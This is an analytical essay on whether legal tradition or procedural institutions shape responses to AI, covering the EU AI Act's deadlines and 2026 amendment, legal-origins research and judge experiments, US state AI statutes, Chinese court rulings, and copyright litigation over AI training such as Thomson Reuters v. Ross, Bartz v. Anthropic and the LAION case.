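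The EU ran into this problem before the Act became law. The 2021 draft classified systems mainly by their intended purpose, but a general-purpose model can write a poem, screen job applicants or answer medical questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Member states had already been working on provisions for general-purpose systems, and included them in the version they agreed on six days later. Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators settled on separate rules for them that December. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that the older approach fitted poorly because generative AI differs from earlier systems in its training, outputs and supply chain.

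The same paper advises lawmakers to use technical proxies sparingly, and the new rules include one. They presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold may soon be out of date, but the Commission can change it through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, where the governments sit, objects within a few months. In Kaplow's terms, this procedure greatly reduces the cost of revising the rule.

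The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules apply in stages over the following three years: bans from February 2025, duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, most other provisions from August 2026, and duties for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027.

### How the deadlines changed in 2026

The amendment that moved some of these dates began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November and known as the "digital omnibus" on AI. A companion proposal would change the GDPR. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

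The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the reasons. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. The Act requires a high-risk system to have, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standards are meant to specify how a company can achieve and demonstrate it. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026 but were still a draft in July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

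The official texts of 2024 and 2026 give these starting dates:

| Duty or ban | 2024 text | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
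| Ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In early December 2026, therefore, everything in the table applies except the two sets of high-risk duties. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025, however, have until August 2027 to comply.

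The delay also exempts high-risk systems launched during the extra 16 months, even after the new deadline passes. A system on the market before its deadline does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements.

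### Overtaken, or adapting?

On one reading, technology and politics overtook the Act before its main duties applied. The first bans took effect almost four years after the proposal, and the duties for hiring tools will take more than six and a half years if the new date holds. *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (Petit and De Cooman, 2020) lists "knee-jerk regulation" as the typical problem of risk regulation, but the problem with the high-risk duties has been delay. Companies that prepared for August 2026 got confirmation only weeks beforehand that the deadline would move, so the Act has not yet given them the certainty that supporters of advance rules promise. In Kaplow's model, the EU bore the cost of revising these duties before they had reduced the cost of a single dispute.

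The other reading is that legislation adapts by amendment. The EU amended the AI Act in just over eight months, after spending more than three years on the original. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause, since much of the Act remains in place. The best evidence for this reading is the amendment's new ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. By 2 December 2026 the ban applied in all 27 member states, more countries than any national court could have bound.

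Each reading is right about a different part of the Act. The EU moved fast when it could state simply what it wanted to forbid, and slowly when companies needed technical detail before they could comply. But the quick ban doesn't support the claim that legislatures act before the harm, because the EU justified it by pointing to "nudification" apps that were already spreading. It was reacting to harm, much as a court does. The high-risk duties are the real attempt to act in advance, but they haven't protected anyone so far.

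The ban also relies on a standard. It covers systems not designed to produce such images if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. Parliament won't need to rewrite the standard whenever image filters improve, but providers will learn exactly what it requires only as regulators and judges apply it.

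## The case that the legal tradition matters less than other institutions

One view is that a country's response to a new harm depends much less on its legal tradition than on who can sue, what a lawsuit costs, how much a winner collects, whether a court can force the defendant to hand over evidence, and whether a regulator oversees the field. The arguments for precedent and for legislation both assume instead that the tradition largely determines the response.

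### Who can sue, and at what cost

These matters vary widely within a single tradition. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, while in England the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs as well. Suppose someone has a 15% chance of winning 1 million on an untried legal theory about AI, and each side would spend 100,000 on lawyers. If each side pays its own, the claim is worth

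0.15 × 1,000,000 − 100,000 = 50,000.

If the loser pays for everyone, the claimant spends nothing when she wins and 200,000 when she loses, so the claim is worth

0.15 × 1,000,000 − 0.85 × 200,000 = −20,000.

A claimant with an untried legal theory might sue in America but not in England, where the loser pays the winner's legal fees, even if judges in both countries would treat her claim the same way. Untried theories tend to have a low chance of success, so the rule on costs most affects the lawsuits that could create new precedents. German losers pay too, but a statutory scale ties the recoverable fees to the amount in dispute, so a claimant can estimate her risk in advance.

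The Hamm ruling on the clinic's chatbot was possible because German law lets a consumer association sue over misleading advertising without an injured customer. In a US federal court, a person without a concrete injury may not be able to sue. Evidence in the Hamm case was also easy to get because the chatbot gave its false answers to a visitor on a public website. A job applicant who suspects a hiring tool treated her unfairly needs the company's internal records. She can demand them before trial in the US, but has much less access to them in Germany.

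None of this proves that the tradition is unimportant, because it may have produced some of these institutions in the first place.

### The legal-origins studies

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008), in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, argue that a country's legal tradition affects its economy. The paper sums up a decade of research that began when the three economists and Robert Vishny scored the laws of 49 countries on how well they protect outside investors. Common law countries scored higher than civil law countries, especially French-tradition ones. Most countries got their tradition from a conqueror or colonial power, so the economists treat it as a cause of later differences rather than a result of them.

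Similar gaps appeared outside finance. At the same income per person, a country in the French tradition required about twice as many steps to open a business in 1999 as a common law country. Its debt collection scored 13.6 points lower on a 100-point scale, and its government's share of bank ownership had been 33 percentage points higher in 1970. Its courts also followed more formal procedures. La Porta and colleagues attribute the pattern to different strategies for controlling economic life, with common law supporting the outcomes of private markets and civil law replacing them with outcomes the state wants. If they are right, the legal tradition works through court procedure and regulation rather than competing with them as an explanation.

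In *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited*, Spamann (2010) re-examined the original index of shareholder protection, which more than a hundred articles had used. He corrected the scores of 33 of the 46 countries he examined. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53, so either set accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other. Many results that rest on the index may therefore not hold. La Porta and colleagues had already responded to earlier criticism by switching to less ambiguous measures, which they say strengthened their findings.

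A second correction concerns speed. In *Legal Origin, Civil Procedure, and the Quality of Contract Enforcement*, Spamann used newer data and found no systematic difference between the traditions in how complex, formal, long or costly a lawsuit is in courts of first instance. By a subjective measure, contracts were easiest to enforce in German and Scandinavian civil law countries, harder in common law countries, and hardest in French civil law countries.

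The legal tradition may also matter less in newer fields of law. Bradford, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?*, compared property law, which is old, with antitrust law, which is recent. Countries with the same legal origin tended to have similar property law, but a shared origin was a weak predictor of similar antitrust law. The wedding planner's claim rests on negligence or contract, which are centuries old, while the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are newer than antitrust law. If the pattern extends to AI, the tradition should noticeably affect her lawsuit but have very little effect on the content of an AI statute.

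### Seven countries' judges decide one case

Comparisons between whole countries can't separate how judges think from the institutions around them. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, reports an attempt to separate the two by giving judges from seven countries the same case. The study's working paper, *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020), describes the design in detail. The team recruited 299 real judges at training seminars: 74 from Germany, 47 from China, 43 from France, 42 from India, 33 from Brazil, 31 from Argentina and 29 from the United States. They also tried to recruit judges in England, without success.

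Each judge had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The researchers adapted the appeal from a real case before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, so that no judge would be applying national law. The defendant had given substantial support to a force that committed war crimes, and the judges had to decide whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crime. They could read both sides' briefs, a statement of agreed facts, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier ruling by the same appeals chamber. The computer recorded what was on the screen. The judges then wrote short reasons and set a prison sentence.

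The computer randomly varied the earlier ruling, the defendant and the sentencing instructions. Some judges saw a ruling that supported conviction, others a ruling that supported acquittal only in passing, and others an acquittal on practically identical facts. The defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful Serb nationalist, a difference that has no bearing on guilt. The sentencing instructions used an example of 10, 25 or 40 years.

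| What the computer varied | Effect on decisions | Chance of so large an effect if the factor made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Acquittal on identical facts, compared with the ruling for conviction | Judges upheld the conviction less often, by 6 percentage points | 16% |
| Weak support for acquittal, compared with the ruling for conviction | Less often, by 5 points | 19% |
| Sympathetic defendant, compared with the unsympathetic one | Less often, by 9 points | 6% |
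| Example sentence | Higher examples led to longer sentences | Below 1% |

Precedent had a smaller estimated effect than the defendant's personality, and judges from common law countries did not follow it more closely than judges from civil law countries. All the Indian judges who saw the acquittal on identical facts still upheld the conviction. The phrase "No Precedent Effects" in the published title is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the strong precedent runs up to an odds ratio of 4. If 75% of judges upheld the conviction after reading the acquittal, an odds ratio that high would mean 92% upheld it after reading the ruling for conviction.

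To compare the traditions, the researchers divided each judge's reading into 500 steps and counted how many edits would turn one judge's sequence of documents into another's. A judge's country explained about 4% of the variation, which is little but more than in any of 100,000 random reshufflings of the judges. The tradition explained less than 1%. Of the 21 possible pairs of countries, five stood out more than India and the United States, the pair that should stand out if common law judges read cases in their own way. American judges gave the smallest share of their time to the statute and the second-largest to the precedent, and Indian judges did nearly the reverse. The judges' written reasons also differed by country but not by tradition.

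However, the study covered only two common law countries, so its findings may mainly reflect differences between India and the United States. England, Canada and Australia might resemble one of them, or one another.

The experiment also left out much of what makes judges follow precedent. The earlier ruling came from the judges' own chamber, not from a higher court that could overturn them. Spamann and colleagues point out that American courts have consistently followed *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Their result is more relevant to new questions that earlier cases don't clearly answer, and much AI litigation so far has raised such questions. A single sitting also cannot test Gennaioli and Shleifer's theory of distinguishing, which concerns a long series of disputes.

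*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a follow-up experiment with 61 US federal judges that used a car accident case instead of the war crimes appeal. It found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions or that precise rules constrained them more than broad standards. This casts some doubt on the cost argument for precise rules, which depends on courts applying them predictably.

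### American states that legislate

Much of America's new AI law comes from state legislatures. California's governor vetoed a first bill on the largest AI models in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It took effect in January 2026, just under two years after legislators introduced the first bill. New York's governor signed a statute on the same subject, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

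Colorado's 2024 statute is closer to the EU's AI Act. It requires companies to take reasonable care that high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, do not discriminate. These duties were due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed them to the end of June 2026. A common law state and the EU wrote similar duties and both postponed them before they took effect, so legal tradition explains neither the choice of rule nor the delay.

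La Porta and colleagues anticipated this kind of evidence, arguing that statutes in common law countries often follow earlier rulings, leave gaps for courts to fill and express "the common law way of doing things". The state statutes borrow from older law. Colorado took "reasonable care" from negligence law, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that the California and New York statutes describe certain risks as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. However, all three states left enforcement of these duties to public officials, so even in a common law system, judges can't develop the borrowed concepts through private lawsuits under the statutes.

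Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order left the state laws in force, because only Congress, the courts or the states themselves could remove them. Companies therefore had to keep complying with laws that the federal government was trying to remove. This conflict comes from the division of power between the federal government and the states. The EU, most of whose members are civil law countries, passed the AI Act partly to avoid the same problem.

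Even the American Law Institute, which is closely tied to American case law, has changed its method for AI. Its summaries of the law, called Restatements, draw general rules from decided cases, but there were few AI cases to draw on. In 2024 the Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in another format, called Principles, which it can address to legislatures and agencies as well as courts. The project's drafters have to propose general rules before most of the disputes arise, much as the drafters of a code do. Their text will bind nobody until a court or legislature adopts it.

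### Chinese courts that rule quickly

China belongs to the wider civil law tradition, and its highest court, the Supreme People's Court, is unusually hostile to precedent. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann 2019) explains that the court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, apart from a small set it has selected. Officials also worry that case law would give judges too much independence from the Communist Party. Yet Chinese courts were among the first in the world to rule on generative AI. Several of the rulings come from three specialized internet courts, which take filings and hold hearings online.

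| Court | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Internet Court | November 2023 | Does copyright protect an image that a user made with an AI image generator? | Yes, because his choice of prompts and settings was original; 500 yuan in damages |
| Guangzhou Internet Court | February 2024 | Is a platform liable if its image generator produces the protected character Ultraman? | Yes; 10,000 yuan in damages |
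| Hangzhou Internet Court | December 2025 | Is a company liable for its chatbot's false answer about a university? | Not without fault, and the company had taken reasonable care |

The Beijing court ruled about nine months after the user made the image. The sums were tiny, which suggests that a country can get early rulings without large damages if suing is cheap and quick.

In the Hangzhou case, the chatbot had promised the user 100,000 yuan if its answer proved wrong. The judges held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise on its own and that this one had not spoken for the company. Air Canada lost a similar argument before the Canadian tribunal, but its chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares, while the Chinese user had asked a general-purpose assistant about a campus the company did not run. A common law judge could have distinguished the two cases on that ground.

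Chinese courts ruled quickly, but their rulings were not coherent. After the Beijing decision, a court in Zhangjiagang refused copyright protection for AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, because the designer could not show enough creative input of her own.

The Supreme People's Court can settle such differences by issuing a guiding case. Since 2010 it has selected and edited rulings that lower courts must take into account in similar disputes. Judges follow the court's summary of the rule rather than the full reasoning. They may quote the summary in their reasons but not as the legal basis of the judgment. A guiding case therefore works more like a short statute than an English precedent. The court had issued only 92 by December 2017. Since 2024, judges have also had to search a larger database of vetted cases.

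A judicial interpretation is even more powerful, because it lets China's Supreme People's Court write general rules that are not tied to any one dispute and that all courts apply. In October 2019 a law professor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required season-ticket holders to scan their faces to enter. He got a first ruling almost 13 months later, in November 2020. An interpretation on facial recognition took effect nationwide in August 2021, 21 months after he sued, compared with more than six years for the GDPR. French and German supreme courts have no comparable power to legislate, so a centralized court with the authority to write rules explains China's speed better than its civil law tradition does.

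The formal ban on citing precedent is also a poor guide to what Chinese judges do. Liu and colleagues analyzed the decisions of 48 Chinese judges in the war crimes experiment. Of the ten who saw the acquittal on identical facts, four upheld the conviction, compared with 32 of the 38 who saw one of the other rulings. Only 14 of the 48 mentioned the earlier ruling in their reasons. In the American part of the experiment, Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, found that judges discussed the precedent in their reasons, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. This contrast may not be replicated, because it depends on ten Chinese judges and the Americans never saw the strongest precedent. If it is, Chinese law could be more coherent than its judgments suggest, but lawyers would struggle to argue against a precedent that the judge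 has followed without mentioning it.

### Do the traditions still reason differently?

The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand denied that similar statutes or outcomes mean the law is similar. In *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging* (1996), he argued that lawyers understand a rule through a mentality formed by their training and history. A civil lawyer looks for the rule's place in a system, while a common lawyer starts from the facts of disputes. Spamann and colleagues quote his description of the gap as an "irreducible epistemological chasm". A follower of Legrand could say that the Colorado statute would mean different things to an American and a German judge, and that a log of which documents a judge opened doesn't show how she understood them. Spamann and colleagues answer that nobody on Legrand's side has stated the difference precisely enough to test.

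Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, used software to compare the vocabulary of the AI Act with that of President Trump's 2025 executive orders on AI. Words such as "compliance", "provider" and "conformity" dominate the European text, while "policy", "promote" and "leadership" dominate the American orders. He concludes that the two reflect distinct modes of legal reasoning. But the AI Act imposes duties on companies, and an executive order instructs government agencies, so their vocabulary would differ even if one country had written both. A comparison of the AI Act with Colorado's statute would be fairer, and a comparison of how judges apply the two would test Legrand's claim more directly.

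Better evidence would come from places where a legal tradition is not paired with its usual institutions. Ireland is a common law country in the EU, so its courts apply the same GDPR and AI Act as German courts. If Legrand is right, Irish and German courts should read a provision differently, at least until the CJEU settles its meaning, and the difference should remain when claimants face similar costs and have similar evidence. A German court has already applied fair use, the American defense that permits some copying without permission, and its reasoning can be compared with that of American judges.

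Quebec has a civil code on the French model but readily allows class actions. If procedure matters more than tradition, AI lawsuits there should resemble those in Ontario or California more than those in France. Germany kept its civil law tradition but changed its procedure in October 2023, when it began allowing consumer associations to claim damages on behalf of groups of consumers. A clear rise in German rulings on AI harms too small for individual lawsuits would favor the institutional explanation if it exceeded the rise in comparable countries without such a reform.

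## Copyright: can an old rule decide whether training an AI is lawful?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the United States and the EU each already had a copyright rule that might cover training such a system, and neither has replaced it since. Copyright therefore allows a fairly direct comparison between a rule that judges made and one that legislators wrote.

Training usually begins with copying. A developer downloads books, articles or pictures, and software uses the copies to adjust the model. Copyright gives owners control over copying, so the developer infringes unless it has permission or an exception applies.

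### The two rules

American judges developed fair use in the nineteenth century, notably in an 1841 dispute over George Washington's letters. Congress put it into the Copyright Act of 1976 without meaning to change it. A court considers at least four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the work that the defendant copied
3. how much of the work the defendant copied, and how important that part was
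4. the effect of the copying on the market for the work or on its value

The judge weighs the answers together, without a formula, and the first and fourth usually matter most. Under the first factor, judges look for a "transformative" use, meaning one with a new purpose or character. A parody, for example, copies part of a song to mock it. Although the four factors now appear in a statute, they are a standard in Kaplow's sense rather than a precise rule.

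In September 2016, the Commission proposed the directive behind the EU's text and data mining exception. The EU adopted it in April 2019, and member states had until June 2021 to write it into national law. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Research organizations, museums, libraries and archives may copy works to mine them for scientific research, even if the owner objects. Anyone else, including a company, may copy works for mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out, but they may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires. For works on the public internet, owners must opt out in an appropriate way, such as in machine-readable form.

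Suppose a company wants to train an image generator on a million photographs from public websites, and the owners of 150,000 of them have opted out. If the exception covers this kind of training, the company can remove those 150,000 before training and lawfully copy the other 850,000. In the United States an opt-out has no such effect, and whether copying the million photographs was lawful may depend on how a judge weighs the four fair use factors years later.

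### Ross: one question, six years

The first American appeals court ruling on AI training came from a lawsuit filed before ChatGPT was released. In May 2020 Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built a search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research platform whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Nobody owns the opinions themselves. Ross had asked for a license to use Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters had refused because Ross was a competitor.

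Ross then paid the company LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant (Montgomery-Reeves, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, 2026). They built many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes. Ross's software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. It showed users only text from public opinions and wrote nothing itself.

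In his first ruling, in 2023, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, left most of the dispute to a jury, including fair use. Earlier courts had let programmers copy a rival's code as an intermediate step towards a new product, and he thought a jury might see Ross's copying in the same way. While preparing for the trial, set for August 2024, he studied the material again, changed his mind and postponed the trial. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), which opens with the remark that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", reversed his earlier ruling on 11 February 2025.

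In his new opinion, Bibas distinguished the programming cases on two grounds. They concerned computer code, which serves a function in a way that ordinary prose doesn't. And the programmers had to copy the code to reach ideas that nobody owned, whereas Ross could have written its questions without the headnotes. Bibas also changed his view of whether copyright protects a headnote, comparing the editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut away from the marble. He checked each of 2,830 headnotes against the memo question and the court opinion it summarized, and found that no reasonable jury could deny copying in 2,243 of them.

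The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and applied the factors as she might have to any rival publisher. The table compares the three sets of answers. Its account of how the appeals court treated each factor comes from *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Factor | Bibas, 2023 | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
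|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For a jury | Thomson Reuters: Ross was building a competing research tool | Thomson Reuters: both companies helped researchers find law |
| Nature of the work | Leaned towards Ross | Ross: headnotes are not very creative | Slightly towards Ross |
| Amount copied | Leaned towards Ross | Ross: users never saw a headnote | Thomson Reuters: Ross took more than it needed |
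| Market | For a jury | Thomson Reuters: harm to Westlaw and to a possible market for training data | Thomson Reuters: Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw |

Both courts ruled for Thomson Reuters, but they disagreed on the third factor. Bibas looked at what reached the public, which included no headnotes. The appeals court asked whether Ross had needed to copy them when it already had about ten million free opinions. Ross replied that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That percentage matches the 21,787 headnotes Thomson Reuters had accused it of copying, rather than the 2,243 in the ruling. The small share didn't help Ross in either court.

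On training itself, TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the appeals court as accepting that the intermediate step "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". The court found this difference insufficient because the trained program served the same purpose as the headnotes. Brinsa quotes the court's rejection of Ross's comparison with the programming cases: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

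The first binding rule therefore came more than six years after the lawsuit began. Ross had closed in 2021 because of the cost of defending itself, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Courts in California and New York, where copyright owners have brought most of the lawsuits against chatbot makers, may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

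### How far Ross reaches

Critics objected to Bibas's reasoning well before the appeal. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, argues that the judge confused the first factor with the fourth. Competition with Westlaw is a good reason to find market harm, but Bibas also used it to decide that Ross's purpose was not new, so the same fact counts twice, on the two factors that matter most. The appeals court partly avoided this by asking what headnotes are for, though Ross's wish to replace Westlaw still features heavily in its reasoning.

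Another objection comes from Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to reach a wide public. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice. Under the merger doctrine, nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Bibas had rejected the defense because there are many ways to state a point of law. But in an example he made up to illustrate the dispute, the opinion and the headnote define originality in nearly the same words. A definition can be shortened accurately in only a few ways, so the objection has some force for headnotes close to the opinion's text. It has less for these 2,243 headnotes, which Bibas chose because their wording was much closer to Ross's questions than to the opinions. The appeals court left open whether copyright protects a headnote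 that repeats an opinion word for word.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the decision. Its article *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the decision as a threat to companies that make generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the reasoning in lawsuits against those companies almost immediately, although the court stressed that Ross's tool was not generative.

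A judge in a chatbot case could easily distinguish Ross. Ross's software competed directly with the one product whose text it had copied, whereas a novelist suing a chatbot maker wrote one of perhaps millions of books in the training data. It is harder to predict how a judge would treat the argument that copying was necessary. Ross had free opinions to work from, but a developer that wants its model to write modern prose has far fewer free sources. Copyright owners would answer that the developer could buy licenses. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, goes further, reading the Third Circuit as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which probably overstates the ruling. Bibas relied on a possible market for training data, but according to Brinsa, the appeals court found market harm because Ross was building a substitute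 for Westlaw.

The same appeals court had recently favored a company that copied much more than Ross. Before hearing Ross's appeal, it held that UpCodes, a start-up that publishes building codes online, would probably succeed with a fair use defense, even though it had posted ten copyrighted technical standards in full. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument for June 11 in 1st appeal*, whose author joined a brief supporting Ross, considered this an ideal precedent for Ross because both start-ups said they were widening access to the law. The most likely explanation for the different rulings is that governments had adopted those standards as law, while a headnote is only a private editor's summary of the law. The distinction is sensible, but Ross could hardly have predicted how much it would matter.

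### Two California judges, two days apart

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco issued the rulings that matter more for chatbots. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors sued the company that makes Claude. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued over Meta's Llama models. Both companies had downloaded books from online libraries of pirated copies.

Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz* on 23 June that training Anthropic's models on the books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that the company had bought. He ruled that keeping pirated books in a permanent central library was not fair use (Goodwin, 2025). Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey* on 25 June that Meta's training was also fair use. Both judges found training highly transformative, since a language model serves a different purpose from a novel. Both also refused to count the license fees that authors might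 have charged for training. If a use is fair, the user owes no fee, so a court can't use the missing fee to prove that the use is unfair. Their rulings contradict that of Bibas, who held that harm to a potential market in training data was enough to count against fair use.

The judges disagreed about the effect of what the models produce. The writers who sued in *Bartz* feared that it would include many competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing writers, which he said is not a harm that copyright prevents. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a teacher helps a few dozen children to write, while one model might let its users produce thousands of romance novels a week. Even if none of them copies a sentence from an existing novel, human authors would sell less because readers have limited time and money. He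 called this market dilution and expected it to defeat fair use in many cases.

Meta won anyway because the plaintiffs had hardly argued the point and had offered no useful evidence for it. Chhabria wrote that the decision "stands only for the proposition that these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" (quoted in TechYes, *Meta ai copyright win fair use warning*). In a table of rulings from July 2026, Contreras (2026) lists the case as a win for Meta but sums up Chhabria's position as "usually not fair use". A lawyer who looked only at the outcomes of *Bartz* and *Kadrey* would think the judges agreed, and would give a developer bad advice.

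The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup held that downloading pirated books infringes copyright by itself, even if the copies are "immediately used for the transformative use and immediately discarded" (quoted in Willkie 2026). Chhabria instead considered Meta's downloads together with the training they served, so the training's transformative purpose also counted in favor of the downloads.

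Alsup's view of piracy proved very expensive for Anthropic. American law lets a court award between 750 and 150,000 dollars for each infringed work, with the highest amounts reserved for willful infringement. The class action covered about 480,000 books, so the possible total ran from

480,000 × 750 = 360 million dollars

to

480,000 × 150,000 = 72 billion dollars.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’* calls this the largest known copyright payout in American history. Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. The settlement is a better guide to the price of piracy than to the price of training, since Alsup had already held that the training was lawful.

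The settlement also ended the chance of an appeal. If the authors had lost at trial or Anthropic had appealed, the Ninth Circuit could have decided whether Alsup was right about training, and its decision would have bound California's federal courts. *Kadrey* hasn't produced a binding ruling either. According to Contreras, nobody took the fair use ruling to an early appeal, and the remaining issues were headed for trial. The most valuable copyright dispute in AI so far produced a large payment and a persuasive opinion, but no binding rule. It also shows how potential damages can keep a precedent from being set, since the prospect of owing up to 72 billion dollars gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle, however good its chances on appeal.

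At the end of July 2026, Contreras listed only three American rulings on fair use in AI training: *Ross*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Copyright owners had by then filed more than 80 lawsuits. More rulings were approaching, though the dates kept being postponed. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, where music publishers object to the use of song lyrics, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) first listed a hearing for 15 July and later changed the date to 21 October. The final written arguments in the consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI were due on 16 October, and a hearing in artists' claims against Stability AI was set for 4 November.

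Lawyers disagree about how much the existing rulings have settled. Morrison Foerster (2026) sees judges moving towards a consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but expects sharp disagreement on other issues. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) concludes that the doctrine "is not marching in a single direction". Both descriptions fit, because judges are converging on the first factor but disagree about the fourth, which can outweigh it.

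### The exception in Hamburg

In the leading German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit association in Hamburg, in 2023 over a single copy of one of his pictures. He had found the picture in LAION's free dataset of nearly six billion images. The dataset holds only links and text descriptions, but to build it, LAION had to download each image so that software could check whether the description matched. LAION made the disputed copy when it downloaded Kneschke's picture from the website of a stock photo agency, whose terms of use prohibited automated programs.

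The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It held that comparing a picture with its description counts as text and data mining because it is a search for correlations. The court applied the exception for scientific research, under which an opt-out has no effect, because LAION gave its dataset to researchers free of charge. Companies' use of the dataset didn't change this. The judges still commented on the opt-out, leaning towards the view that one written in ordinary language is machine-readable because modern software can interpret it.

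The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg upheld the result on 10 December 2025, though, as in Ross, for partly different reasons. It disagreed with the lower court on the opt-out and held that LAION could also rely on the general exception, because Kneschke had not shown that software could process such a sentence in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

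Under the appeals court's approach, the legal effect of the same sentence can change over time. "No automated programs" did not bar LAION from copying in 2021, but it might bar a developer whose software can read it in 2026. This lets the law adapt without an amendment, but it also makes the opt-out less certain, because owners and developers have to judge what software could do on the day of copying. Even an opt-out in a standard technical format can fail. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected one from a group of news publishers because their instructions to web crawlers excluded only named bots.

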